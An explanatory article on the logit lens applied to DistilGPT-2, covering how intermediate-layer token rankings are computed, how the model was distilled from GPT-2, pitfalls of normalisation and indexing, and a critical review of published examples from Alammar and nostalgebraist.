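# Reading DistilGPT-2's predictions layer by layer through token rankings

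## What is DistilGPT-2, and how does it rank the next token?

DistilGPT-2 is a small English-language model that Hugging Face released in 2019. It is a compressed version of the smallest GPT-2 model, which OpenAI released the same year. Given a stretch of text, both models score each of the 50,257 tokens (words and pieces of words) in a fixed vocabulary, and a higher score means a likelier continuation. Sorting the scores ranks the candidates for the next token.

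DistilGPT-2 computes its next-token scores in six layers, but a researcher can apply the scoring step after an earlier layer to get a ranking from the unfinished computation. These early rankings are easy to over-interpret. Judging them takes some knowledge of how the model produces its final ranking and what its training did and did not reward.

### One prompt through the model

The tokenizer splits the prompt "The cat sat on the" into five tokens: "The", " cat", " sat", " on" and " the". Each space is part of the token that follows it, so " cat" in mid-sentence and "cat" at the start of a line are different vocabulary entries. According to Hugging Face's *DistilGPT2*, the model's official description, this is GPT-2's tokenizer, a byte-level version of byte pair encoding. Byte pair encoding builds a vocabulary by merging fragments that often occur side by side, so a common word is usually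 one token and a rare word is split into several.

Each token then becomes a vector of 768 numbers. The embedding matrix has a row for every vocabulary entry, and a second table has a row for each of the 1,024 possible positions in a text. The model adds the token's row to its position's row, and the sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position.

Six blocks follow, and every block contains two sublayers. The first is attention: twelve heads, working in parallel, carry information to a position from itself and from earlier positions, never from later ones. In the example, attention is the only route by which anything about the cat can reach the final " the". The second sublayer is a feed-forward network that handles each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 768. If h is the residual stream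 entering a block, the block computes

a = h + attention(norm₁(h))

h′ = a + feedforward(norm₂(a))

where each norm is a layer norm. It subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies every entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Neither line replaces h. Each sublayer adds a vector to what is already there, so the stream after the last block is the starting vector plus twelve additions, two from each block. The blocks carry the numbers 0 to 5, and the value of the stream after a given block is the hidden state at that layer.

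Two steps remain after block 5. The final layer norm rescales the hidden state, and the unembedding matrix turns the result into scores. This matrix also has one row of 768 numbers per vocabulary entry, and a token's score, its logit, is the dot product of its row with the rescaled hidden state:

zᵢ = uᵢ · norm(h₅)

This produces 50,257 logits, each from one dot product. A hidden state from an earlier layer also has 768 numbers, so the same two steps can be applied to it, but the output may not mean much.

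The blocks process all five positions together, and each position ends with its own full set of logits, which rank candidates for the token after it. The logits at " cat" rank candidates for what follows "The cat", and the prompt already contains the answer, " sat". Only the logits at the final " the" rank candidates for a token that hasn't been written yet. The one-token offset confuses people when they first look at these rankings. The hidden state at " cat" should yield " sat" or some other plausible verb, and a ranking with " cat" at the top would be a poor prediction.

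### Logits, probabilities and ranks

A logit by itself is hard to interpret. It can be negative, it has no fixed scale, and adding the same constant to all 50,257 logits would leave the predictions exactly as they were. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary held only four candidates for the token after "The cat sat on the", with these invented logits:

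| Candidate | Logit | Probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| " mat" | 5 | 70.4% | 1 |
| " floor" | 4 | 25.9% | 2 |
| " table" | 2 | 3.5% | 3 |
| " moon" | −1 | 0.2% | 4 |

The candidates are in the same order in both columns because the exponential function always rises and every candidate shares one denominator, so a larger logit must become a larger probability. Softmax does change the spacing between candidates. Haskins and Adams (2025) state in *Distilled Circuits* that a logit difference of x makes one token eˣ times as likely as the other. The logit for " mat" is one point higher than the logit for " floor", so " mat" is about 2.7 times as likely.

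A token's rank is its place in this order, with 1 for the highest logit, so anyone who only wants ranks can skip softmax. Ranks discard the spacing between logits. If " floor" had scored 4.9, it would still be at rank 2, but the top two candidates would be almost tied. The loss is worse far down the list. A token at rank 100 is in the top 0.2 percent of the vocabulary, but its probability may be negligible if a few candidates account for nearly all of the total. The token at rank 1 also isn't always the one that appears in generated text, because a program may either take the top candidate or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

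### One matrix at both ends

GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 each use a single matrix, with 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, for both embedding and unembedding. The parameter counts confirm this. A model card on Hugging Face for a distillation of GPT-2 into the same six-layer shape as DistilGPT-2 gives 124,439,808 parameters for the teacher and 81,912,576 for the student. The teacher has six more blocks than the student, so each block has 7,087,872 parameters. Subtracting the student's six blocks from its total leaves 39,385,344 parameters. One vocabulary matrix accounts for 38,597,376 of these, and the position table and the gain and bias of the final layer norm account for exactly the remaining 787,968, so the model can't have a second vocabulary matrix.

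Because the input and output steps share a vocabulary matrix, the vector that enters the model at " cat" contains the same row that the output step later uses to score " cat" as a candidate. DistilGPT-2 has half as many blocks as its teacher but only a third fewer parameters, because the vocabulary matrix did not shrink. That matrix makes up 47 percent of the smaller model.

### Size, speed and accuracy

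*DistilGPT2* (Sanh, 2020), an early model card, lists 6 layers, 768 dimensions and 12 attention heads, and says the model is on average twice as fast as GPT-2. GPT-2, its teacher, has 12 layers and the same width and number of heads. Hugging Face trained DistilGPT-2 on OpenWebTextCorpus, an open reproduction of the WebText collection that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. According to the official description, training took one week on eight V100 graphics processors.

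Compression cost some accuracy. The usual measure is perplexity, which starts from the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next in a test text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(actual next token))

with the sum running over all N tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over 20 candidates at every step, always including the right one, would have a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. On WikiText-103, a benchmark drawn from Wikipedia articles, Hugging Face reports 21.1 for DistilGPT-2 against 16.3 for GPT-2. Turned back into probabilities, the student gave the correct token about 4.7 percent and the teacher about 6.1 percent, taking the geometric mean over the test set.

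Hugging Face, which made the student, reported both figures, 21.1 and 16.3, for models after further training on WikiText-103's training set. The figures therefore don't measure the weights that people download and inspect. In January 2020, Hugging Face revised its results after fixing a bug in its evaluation scripts that had inflated scores on average. Both figures appear in the corrected notes, Hugging Face's *Distil* (2020).

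### Learning from GPT-2's whole distribution

Ordinary training gives a language model one correct answer per position. If the text continues with " mat", the other 50,256 tokens all count as equally wrong. Distillation also trains the student to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every token when it processes the same text. In these probabilities, called soft targets, " floor" is much more likely than " moon".

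A confident teacher gives most candidates probabilities so close to zero that they would hardly influence the training. The remedy is a temperature T, which divides every logit before the softmax:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 2, the value Hugging Face used, the four invented candidates have probabilities of 53.2, 32.3, 11.9 and 2.6 percent. The order is unchanged, but " moon" is now about fifteen times as probable as before.

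The Kullback-Leibler divergence then measures how far the student's distribution lies from the teacher's:

KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σᵢ pᵢ(teacher) · ln( pᵢ(teacher) / pᵢ(student) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it weights each token's error by the teacher's probability for that token. The invented logits show the effect of temperature. If a student copies the teacher perfectly except that it swaps the logits of " mat" and " floor", the divergence at T = 1 is 0.45. If it swaps " table" and " moon" instead, the divergence is only 0.10. At T = 2 the figures become 0.10 and 0.14, so the mistake at the bottom of the list now produces the larger divergence. DistilGPT-2's training therefore penalized ordering errors well below rank 1 in the ranking produced by the model's last step.

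Hugging Face published its training code, with notes titled *Distil*, in a folder called "distillation". The code combines this divergence with two further terms. The weights for the actual run appear in a forum thread, *Distilgpt2 pre-training configuration*, where a reply to a research group supplied what it described as the exact settings. Together they give

loss = 5 · T² · KL + 2 · (next-token loss) + 1 · (cosine loss)

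The factor T² compensates for the temperature, which would otherwise shrink the divergence's effect on the student's weights. The next-token loss is the usual negative log probability of the token that follows. To compute it, the code drops the logits at the last position and the label at the first, so that each position's logits are compared with the next token. The cosine loss compares the directions of corresponding hidden states in the student and teacher. The three losses have different scales, so their weights of 5, 2 and 1 don't give their relative influence on training.

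The research group had asked because its own attempt had failed, with the student's perplexity on WikiText-103 staying above 80. The group had given the next-token loss a weight of 0.5, compared with 2.0 in the reply, but the two runs also differed in several other settings, so it is unclear from the thread which difference mattered.

### Where the six layers came from

DistilGPT-2 started training with weights copied from GPT-2. A script in the same folder copies GPT-2's blocks 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11 into the student's blocks 0 to 5, in that order, along with the token embeddings, the position table, the final layer norm and the output matrix. Comments in the script list GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 as one of the two pairs it is for. The forum reply also supports this, since it lists a file of starting weights named "gpt2_0247911", which is the six block numbers run together. An earlier version of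 the code, from Hugging Face's *[distillation] big update w/ new weights* (2019), has the same list for students of BERT and RoBERTa, two other language models, before it supported GPT-2.

Copying whole blocks works only if teacher and student have vectors of the same width, which is 768 for both models here. *GUIDE* (2025), a paper on initialising students from larger teachers, criticises this restriction as too tight for very large models. The copied blocks kept GPT-2's attention heads, but some now received different inputs. Block 7 of GPT-2 had always received the output of block 6. As block 3 of the student, it received the output of what had been block 4, and training had to adjust the weights to this change. According to the posted settings, training made four passes over the data and held the position table fixed. All other weights could change, including the vocabulary matrix, so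 DistilGPT-2's unembedding started out identical to GPT-2's but may have changed during training.

The cosine loss is the only term that acts directly on hidden states, and it bears on whether middle layers should be readable at all. The code collects the hidden states of every layer in both models but uses only the last entry of each list. An optional squared-error term on the logits has zero weight in the posted settings. Unlike some distillation methods, DistilGPT-2's does not match teacher and student at intermediate layers.

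Training therefore did not directly optimize the hidden states at layers 0 to 4 to be readable through the unembedding. It still shaped them, because errors at the output led to adjustments in every block, and because whatever a block adds to the residual stream stays in the sum that the final step scores, unless a later block cancels it. This may have pushed the early additions toward directions that the unembedding can use, but the running total need not look like a prediction before the end.

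## How is a ranking computed at an intermediate layer?

A researcher can run DistilGPT-2's output step early, for example on the state after block 2, and get a ranking of the whole vocabulary. This procedure is the logit lens. It needs no training and leaves the model unchanged. For a given layer and position it has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and keep hₗ, the hidden state at that position after block l.
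2. Apply the model's final layer norm to hₗ.
3. Take the dot product of the result with every row of the unembedding matrix, which gives 50,257 logits.
4. Sort the tokens by logit, highest first.

As a formula, the logit and rank of token i at layer l are

zᵢ(l) = uᵢ · norm(hₗ)

rankᵢ(l) = 1 + the number of tokens j with zⱼ(l) > zᵢ(l)

The first line is the model's output formula with hₗ in place of h₅. The norm is still the final layer norm, with the gain and bias learned for use after block 5. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025), a toolkit for newer models, and *TriLens* (2026), a paper on detecting false answers from language models, both give the same formula with a softmax around it.

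Running the model once on "The cat sat on the" gives six rankings at the final " the", one for each layer, and all six rank candidates for the next token. At layer 5 the formula is the model's own output step, so checking that the result matches the model's real logits, as it should, is a convenient test of any implementation.

### Two origins in 2020

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist named the method the "logit lens" in *interpreting GPT*, an August 2020 post on the forum LessWrong. Most of the post is about the largest GPT-2, which has 48 blocks and a hidden state of 1,600 numbers. The post starts from the shared vocabulary matrix, which converts between tokens and vectors. At the bottom of the model, the matrix turns vectors into the input tokens, and at the top it turns them into predictions. When nostalgebraist applied it to the vectors in between, the results often made sense.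 nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" as a caution, because they expected the hidden states to hold other information that scores over tokens can't express.

A commenter on the post points out that a paper on BERT, a model trained to restore masked words in a sentence, had used essentially the same technique a few months earlier. In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) fed the hidden states of every layer into the output layer, which had been trained only on the last layer's. They masked nothing, so the decoded text was a reconstruction of the input. In most of the BERT variants they tried, decoding the intermediate layers recovered more than 80 percent of the tokens. For one sentence about a "bittersweet and lyrical mix", layers 8 and 9 of BERT returned every word, while the final layer changed "bittersweet" to "sadseet". In GPT-2 the same operation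 should yield the next token, because its output step was trained to score next tokens.

Ecco, an open-source Python library for inspecting language models, brought the technique to DistilGPT-2. *Ecco* (Alammar, 2021) credits nostalgebraist for the plots of token rankings across layers. Alammar's tutorial *Finding the Words to Say* (2021) uses DistilGPT-2 for many of its examples.

### Why a middle layer can be readable

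Blocks only add to the residual stream, so the last hidden state contains every earlier one as a term in a sum:

h₅ = hₗ + everything that blocks l+1 to 5 add

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing neural network, states that in a model that normalises the input of each sublayer, the logit lens gives the output the model would produce if every later sublayer added zero. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 are models of this type. A ranking at layer 3 is therefore the real output of a DistilGPT-2 without blocks 4 and 5, and it resembles the full model's ranking only if those blocks would have changed little. The lens is not equivalent to zeroing the later sublayers in models that normalise after each addition, because the later norms would still transform the state. The chess network has this design, so the study had to modify the method by zeroing the later sublayers but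 keeping their norms.

As nostalgebraist pointed out, addition also makes it easy for all layers to use the same coordinates. A block that adds nothing passes the state on unchanged, and it learns to do more only if training favours it. Transformer training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, and nostalgebraist argued that this favours many small changes over one large change. If one layer makes a change of size 1, the penalty is 1. If five layers each make a change of 0.2, the total is 5 × 0.2², or 0.2. The argument is loose, because the penalty applies to the weights and not to the vectors that the layers add, but it gives some reason to expect the state to move gradually toward its final value.

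The BERT experiments suggest that architecture cannot be the whole explanation. Kao and colleagues considered whether additive connections and layer norms might be enough to make every layer decodable, but noted that BERT-base and BERT-large have both features, and the output layer recovered the input far less accurately from BERT-large, especially from its early layers. They were still investigating the cause when they published. Another of their results fits the idea of shared coordinates. They repeated the layers of ALBERT-large, a BERT variant whose layers all have the same weights, until it was 50 layers deep, and its output layer still recovered about 80 percent of the tokens without further training.

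### The rotation thought experiment

The architecture doesn't guarantee that a middle layer will be readable. To show why, *interpreting GPT* describes a hypothetical model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first applies an arbitrary rotation to the vector it receives. A rotation loses no information, and later layers can compensate for it, so this model would rank the final candidates just as GPT-2 does. But the logit lens would produce nonsense from its middle layers.

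A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose the unembedding row for " is" is (1, 0) and the row for " are" is (0, 1). The state (2, 1) then gives " is" a logit of 2 and " are" a logit of 1. Rotating the state by 90 degrees gives (−1, 2), and " are" now leads by 3. If a later layer rotates the state back, " is" leads again. Someone reading the rankings would conclude that the model had changed its prediction twice, although only the coordinate system had changed.

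To rotate (2, 1) to (−1, 2), a residual block would have to add (−3, 1), which is longer than the original vector. A rotation this large at every layer is therefore unlikely, but smaller changes of coordinates are still possible, and DistilGPT-2's training loss did not penalise them at layers 0 to 4. Researchers later trained a separate correction for each layer to deal with such changes.

The construction of DistilGPT-2 gives a little indirect evidence about whether GPT-2's blocks share coordinates. Hugging Face placed a copy of GPT-2's block 7 directly after a copy of block 4. If each block of GPT-2 had used its own coordinates, the copy of block 7 would have received a state in the wrong coordinates. The student still trained successfully, but four passes over the training data could have corrected much of the mismatch.

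### What each display keeps and loses

A readout at one layer and one position consists of 50,257 numbers, and every plot leaves out nearly all of them. Suppose that the vocabulary again has only four candidates after "The cat sat on the", with the same invented final probabilities as before, and that two middle layers, A and B, give these results:

| Candidate | Layer A | Layer B | Final layer |
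|---|---|---|---|
| " mat" | 48.5% | 45.6% | 70.4% |
| " floor" | 32.5% | 50.4% | 25.9% |
| " table" | 14.6% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| " moon" | 4.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Rank of " mat" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Divergence from final layer | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0 |

A top-k list prints the k highest-ranked tokens at each layer. Ecco's `layer_predictions` shows ten by default, with their probabilities. nostalgebraist's best-known grids print only the top token at each layer and position, coloured by its logit. These lists are the best choice for a first look because they don't require guessing which tokens matter. However, they don't show a token until it enters the list, so a top-ten display misses a candidate's rise from rank 20,000 to rank 11, which may be most of its climb.

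A plot can follow one token through the layers by showing the rank of the token that the model finally chose. nostalgebraist plotted the rank of the final top prediction, whether or not it matched the real text. Ecco's `rankings` function follows the token that the program generated, which may be below rank 1 even at the last layer if the program sampled it at random. Both plots select the token after the output is known, and neither shows which tokens ranked above it or whether another token was rising just as fast. This makes a good rank for " mat" at layer 3 look like early progress toward the answer.

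Ecco's `rankings_watch` shows the ranks of a chosen set of tokens at one position, such as " is" and " are" after a subject that might be singular or plural. This is useful when the possible answers are known, but it leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. If a layer ranks " are" 5,000th and " is" 6,000th after a plural subject, it has the pair in the correct order but isn't close to predicting either word.

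These ranks don't show how far apart the logits are. In layer B, " mat" has a logit of 4.5 and " floor" has 4.6, so a change of just over 0.1 would reverse their order. A large change can also leave the order the same. If the lead of " mat" over " floor" shrinks from 5 points to 1, the ratio of their probabilities falls from about 148 to 2.7, but " mat" stays at rank 1. Ranks are even less stable far down the list. If the 50,257 logits followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, a change of 0.1 would move a token near the middle by about a thousand places. A plot that colours cells by rank could make such a small change in logit look large.

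The simplest remedy is to report the logit difference as well. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026), a study of factual errors in language models, uses the correct token's logit minus that of its strongest competitor at the final readout. This difference is positive when the correct token ranks first and negative when the competitor does, and its size is the margin between them.

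Probabilities preserve the margins among the leading candidates, but they are close to zero for all other tokens, so a rise from rank 20,000 to rank 500 may be impossible to see. Unlike ranks, probabilities also depend on the overall scale of the logits. The invented logits at layer A are 0.4 times those at the final layer. Both layers rank the four candidates identically, but the difference in scale alone lowers the probability of " mat" from 70.4 percent at the final layer to 48.5 percent at layer A.

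DistilGPT-2's training used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the student with the teacher. The same formula can compare a layer's entire distribution with the final one, with the final distribution in the teacher's place and the layer's in the student's.

Layers A and B have nearly the same divergence from the final layer. Layer A ranks every candidate in the right order but spreads its probability too widely, while layer B ranks the wrong token first. The divergence cannot distinguish between these errors because it measures the size of the disagreement without identifying the tokens responsible. *TriLens* uses entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which measures how widely a layer spreads its probability. Entropy does not require a comparison with the final layer, and it does not show which token ranks first either.

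Divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance. Swapping them for layer A raises the result from 0.15 to 0.24. This caused trouble in the original post, where nostalgebraist preferred divergence as the most complete measure and used it to argue that GPT-2 discards its input abruptly after the first layer and then moves smoothly toward its prediction. After an objection in the comments, nostalgebraist added plots measured from the input instead of the output and called the first picture misleading. The jump after the first layer remained in the new plots but was far smaller.

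### A normalisation example

Some implementations of the logit lens skip the final layer norm. This may seem harmless to anyone who only wants ranks, since dividing every logit by the same positive number cannot change their order. However, the norm does more than divide. With μ for the mean of the state's entries, σ for their standard deviation, g for the learned gain and b for the learned bias, the logit of token i is

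zᵢ = (1/σ) Σₖ uᵢₖ gₖ (hₖ − μ) + uᵢ · b

The gain multiplies each coordinate by a different number before the dot product, which can change the order of the tokens. The bias adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, and the division by σ determines how large that amount is relative to the part that depends on the prompt.

Consider a model whose hidden state has three numbers, and suppose that the state at some layer is (3, 1, −1). The unembedding rows are (1, 0, 0) for " is", (0, 1, 0) for " are" and (0.5, 0, −0.4) for " was". The final layer norm has a gain of (0.5, 1, 2) and no bias. The mean of the state is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.63, so the standardised state is (1.22, 0, −1.22). The gain turns this into (0.61, 0, −2.45). Each version of the state gives different logits:

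| Version of the state | " is" | " are" | " was" | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.90 | " is" |
| Standardised, without gain | 1.22 | 0.00 | 1.10 | " is" |
| Full layer norm | 0.61 | 0.00 | 1.29 | " was" |

The raw state has its largest value in the first coordinate, the only one that affects the score for " is". The learned gain halves this coordinate and doubles the third, where the state's value and the weight for " was" are both negative, so their product adds to the score for " was". Only the full norm gives the ranking that the model would give if this were its last layer. The middle row matters because nostalgebraist's published plots also use states after standardisation but before the learned gain and bias. The plots therefore differ from the textbook formula, although that formula is usually attributed to nostalgebraist.

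### Does Ecco normalise the earlier layers?

Ecco obtains its hidden states from Hugging Face's GPT-2 code, which also runs DistilGPT-2. TextFlint's *Source code for transformers.models.gpt2.modeling_gpt2*, a copy of an older release, shows that this code stores the current state just before each block runs. For DistilGPT-2, the first six entries are the sum of token and position embeddings and the outputs of blocks 0 to 4, all without the final layer norm. After block 5, the code applies the final layer norm and stores the result as the seventh entry.

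Ecco does not apply the final layer norm to the intermediate states before unembedding them. According to the code in Ecco's *Language Model*, the library drops the embedding entry and passes the remaining six states and the unembedding to an output object, but not the final layer norm. In Ecco's *Output*, the functions `layer_predictions`, `rankings` and `rankings_watch` all apply the unembedding directly to each state. The rows for layers 0 to 4 therefore show the raw readout, and only the row for layer 5 includes the norm.

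The last row is correct, but the change from layer 4 to layer 5 combines what block 5 adds to the state with the effect of applying the norm for the first time. In the three-number example, if the state after layer 4 were (3, 1, −1) and block 5 added nothing, Ecco would rank " is" first at layer 4 and " was" first at layer 5. A reader would attribute the reversal to block 5, although the norm alone caused it. For this reason, the published DistilGPT-2 plot in which " are" overtakes " is" only in the last row needs rechecking. The size of the effect depends on the learned gains, the bias and the prompt, so the check requires redrawing the plot with the norm applied to every row.

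Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, a teaching notebook on the smallest GPT-2, has the same omission as Ecco. It applies the unembedding directly to whichever hidden state the user selects.

A researcher who adds the norm should avoid applying it twice. For DistilGPT-2, the states after blocks 0 to 4 need the norm and the unembedding, but Hugging Face's last entry is already normalised and needs only the unembedding. In the three-number example, applying the norm a second time gives " is" and " are" the same logit, 0.46. Ruscio and Thompson made this mistake in an earlier version of their paper, and it distorted several numbers and one conclusion. They then tested single and double normalisation on eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 50 prompts for each. The top token matched the model's own in 96 to 100 percent of cases with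 correct normalisation, and in 16 to 88 percent with double normalisation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, avoids the error by normalising a state only if it is not already the output of a norm layer.

### Layer numbers and positions

The embedding entry causes an off-by-one problem. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes the list of hidden states as the output of each layer plus an optional initial entry for the embeddings. DistilGPT-2 has six layers and seven hidden states, and an index in Hugging Face's list is one higher than the number of the block that produced the state:

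| State in DistilGPT-2 | Index in Hugging Face's list | Row in Ecco | Final norm already applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, before block 0 | 0 | Omitted | No |
| After block 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| After block 1 | 2 | 1 | No |
| After block 2 | 3 | 2 | No |
| After block 3 | 4 | 3 | No |
| After block 4 | 5 | 4 | No |
| After block 5 | 6 | 5 | Yes |

"Layer 3" may therefore refer to the state before or after block 3. Some authors also read the stream in the middle of a block. The character-counting study takes one reading before the attention sublayer and another before the feed-forward sublayer, so its first reading for a block is the state Ecco shows in the row for the previous block.

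The ranking at index 0 reflects the input token, not a prediction of the next one. The model has only added a position vector to the token's embedding, and the unembedding reuses the embedding matrix. In the Calvin University notebook, the readout at index 0 ranked each of the ten tokens of "Alice is my aunt, so my mother is her" first in its own list. Below " aunt" were words such as " niece" and " grandmother", which resemble " aunt" but are not likely to follow it. A plot that includes index 0 will therefore seem to show the model changing its prediction in the first block.

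Positions need a similar adjustment, since the state at one token predicts the next. Ecco takes the position of the predicted token and subtracts one to find the state. If the five tokens of "The cat sat on the" have positions 0 to 4, a request for position 5 reads the state at the final " the". Requesting position 0 in `layer_predictions` raises an error because no state comes before the first token. Ranks can also start at either 0 or 1. Ecco gives the top token rank 1, while Ruscio and Thompson count the tokens that score strictly higher than the target, so their top token gets 0.

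### Tokens with a leading space

Each ranking is for one exact vocabulary entry, and `rankings_watch` requires that entry's ID number. Someone who looks up "is" without its leading space will follow the wrong token, which may rank poorly in mid-sentence even if the model strongly favours the word. Many entries can be near-duplicates. In the Calvin University notebook, the ten entries closest to the embedding of " her" include "Her", " Her" and " HER", as well as several forms of "she". Each has its own logit and rank. A stray space at the end of a prompt causes the reverse problem, because the space is already part of the input and the natural next token may no longer begin with one.

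Ruscio and Thompson choose the target by joining the prompt, a space and the answer into one string, tokenizing it, and taking the first token that belongs to the answer. This is safe because it gives the version of the token that the tokenizer would produce in that position. It also makes clear that if the tokenizer splits the answer, such as a long name or a rare word, the rank refers only to the first piece, which other words may also begin with.

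## What do the rankings show in DistilGPT-2 and larger GPT-2 models?

The best-known rankings from DistilGPT-2 are a few single-prompt examples that Alammar published in 2021 using Ecco. nostalgebraist's observations about the largest GPT-2, usually called GPT2-XL, also come from a few short passages. Other researchers have since used thousands of tokens to measure how rankings change, but they studied GPT-2, GPT2-XL and models from other families, so applying their results to DistilGPT-2 is an extrapolation.

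### Alammar's examples

The simplest example in *Finding the Words to Say* uses DistilGPT-2 with the prompt " 1, 1,". Alammar lists the top candidates after each of the six layers, then tracks the rank of the selected token, " 1". The state at the last position started as a comma, so " 1" may rank well because attention carried the earlier " 1" forward, or because " 1" is a common token after a comma. Running " 7, 7," as well and comparing the ranks of both digits across layers would help separate these explanations.

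Alammar suggests that such plots give a sense of which layer did most to raise a token. Judging this from ranks is risky because they don't show how much a token's logit changed.

Some of the other examples come from different models. In the introductory notes to Ecco, Alammar has GPT-2 complete a sentence about the location of Heathrow Airport. " London" reaches rank 1, ahead of candidates including Birmingham and Manchester, only at layer 11. This is the last layer of the 12-layer GPT-2 and doesn't exist in DistilGPT-2, so the example is about DistilGPT-2's teacher.

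The paper on Ecco tracks the rankings of output tokens across layers for a numbered list of European Union countries that stops after Bulgaria. Alammar's caption refers to "the 12 layers of GPT2-XL", but GPT2-XL has 48, so it is unclear which model produced the plot. Ecco sampled each output token from the 50 highest-ranked tokens instead of always taking the first.

Alammar gave DistilGPT-2 the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", which is part of a test of subject-verb agreement that Linzen and colleagues described in 2016. The subject, "keys", is plural, so " are" is correct, but the nearest noun is the singular "cabinet". Alammar found that DistilGPT-2 ranked " is" above " are" at layers 0 to 4 and ranked " are" higher only at layer 5.

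Alammar thought this was probably similar to an effect in BERT, where the final layer is the most specialised for the training task. He left open whether layer 5 holds most of the ability to choose the right verb or is the last step of a circuit spanning several layers. The reversal also needs rechecking, because Ecco applies the final layer norm only in the last row.

Even if the reversal survives that check, the early preference for " is" has more than one possible source. " is" is the more common verb in most English text, so a layer that held no information about the subject might still favour it. A layer might also follow the nearest noun. Alammar plotted a second sentence, "The key to the cabinets", which can separate these explanations:

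| What drives the ranking | "The keys to the cabinet" | "The key to the cabinets" |
|---|---|---|
| General frequency | " is" | " is" |
| Nearest noun | " is" | " are" |
| Subject of the sentence | " are" | " is" |

Alammar's discussion covers only the first sentence, where frequency and the nearest noun both favour " is". A correct ranking on the second sentence can be misleading, because a layer that always ranked " is" higher would get that sentence right and the first one wrong. Two sentences about keys are too few to establish how DistilGPT-2 handles agreement.

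*Finding the Words to Say* also includes figures on the genders that a model associates with different professions. Alammar claims only that such plots can help show where a bias might emerge, and he refers readers to more systematic work. These prompts also need a baseline, because a layer may rank " he" above " she" after every profession. In that case, the order after "nurse" or "doctor" alone reveals little about that profession. It is more useful to measure how much the logit difference between the two pronouns changes from one profession to another. Alammar recommends treating visualisations as a way to build intuition and a starting point for testable hypotheses, which seems right for all of these examples.

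### Early guesses in GPT2-XL

For the main plots in *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist used 20 consecutive tokens from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and read every other layer of GPT2-XL. The abstract appeared after GPT-2's release, so the model could not have memorised it. Some of the early top tokens were wrong in instructive ways:

| End of the text so far | Early top token | Actual next token |
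|---|---|---|
| "We train GPT-3" | "000" | "," |
| "GPT-3, an" | " enormous" or " massive" | " aut" |
| "an aut" | "oreceptor" | "oregressive" |
| "model with 175" | " million" | " billion" |

"Autoreceptor" is a real word and "175 million" is a natural phrase, so "oreceptor" and " million" fit the last few words but not the passage. The later layers corrected "oreceptor" to "oregressive", but they replaced " million" with a comma, which was also wrong. Changes in the later layers therefore don't always improve the prediction.

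nostalgebraist described a general trend with three phases. The very early layers often give nonsense, such as "Garland". Shallow guesses follow, with the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses. Some of these phases are missing at some positions. Plots of the final top token's rank add that, in most cases, the middle layers had already narrowed the field to a few candidates, though not necessarily in their final order.

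Ranks also suggest that input tokens do not vanish after the first layer, although nostalgebraist had first thought they did. Many still ranked in the hundreds or thousands at later layers, and even rank 1,000 is within the top 2 percent of the vocabulary. How high a token still ranked depended on its context as well as on the token itself. For example, the ranks of three commas in the same passage changed very differently across the layers.

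Another example tests whether the model can repeat a rare word. The prompt first states that people sometimes mean a state of matter when they say "plasma", then begins a second sentence with "Other times, when people say". GPT2-XL correctly predicted " plasma" next, but the token ranked poorly until the last few layers. This surprised nostalgebraist, since the prompt repeats the phrase "when people say" and already contains the answer.

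One possible explanation is that later layers may have retrieved the word through attention from the position of the first "plasma", where it kept an unusually good rank through the layers. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens for this purpose, but also gave a counterexample from the GPT-3 abstract, where the model did not preserve "G" and "PT" well at their first appearance. A word that ranks poorly at the end of a prompt may still be available to the model from another position.

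In another example, the input repeated the same text exactly. Even after several repetitions, only the upper half of the network ranked the next token of the pattern highly. This fits the late recovery of " plasma", but two examples aren't enough to establish that GPT2-XL always copies in its later layers.

### What a feed-forward network adds to a ranking

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, studied the updates behind these changes. They split the vector that each feed-forward network adds to the hidden state into smaller updates, one for each inner unit of the network. Apart from a constant bias,

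feedforward(x) = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ

where vᵢ is a fixed vector of learned weights and mᵢ is a number that depends on the input. In DistilGPT-2, the sum has 3,072 terms per block, or 18,432 in the whole model. Leaving aside the final layer norm, unit i changes the logit of token t by

mᵢ (uₜ · vᵢ)

The part in brackets does not depend on the prompt. Suppose it is 0.5 for " mat", 0.4 for " floor" and −0.3 for " moon". If mᵢ is 2, the unit raises the first two logits by 1.0 and 0.8 and lowers the third by 0.6. If mᵢ is 0.2, each change is a tenth as large. When mᵢ is positive, the unit always raises the logits of the same tokens, and the prompt determines by how much.

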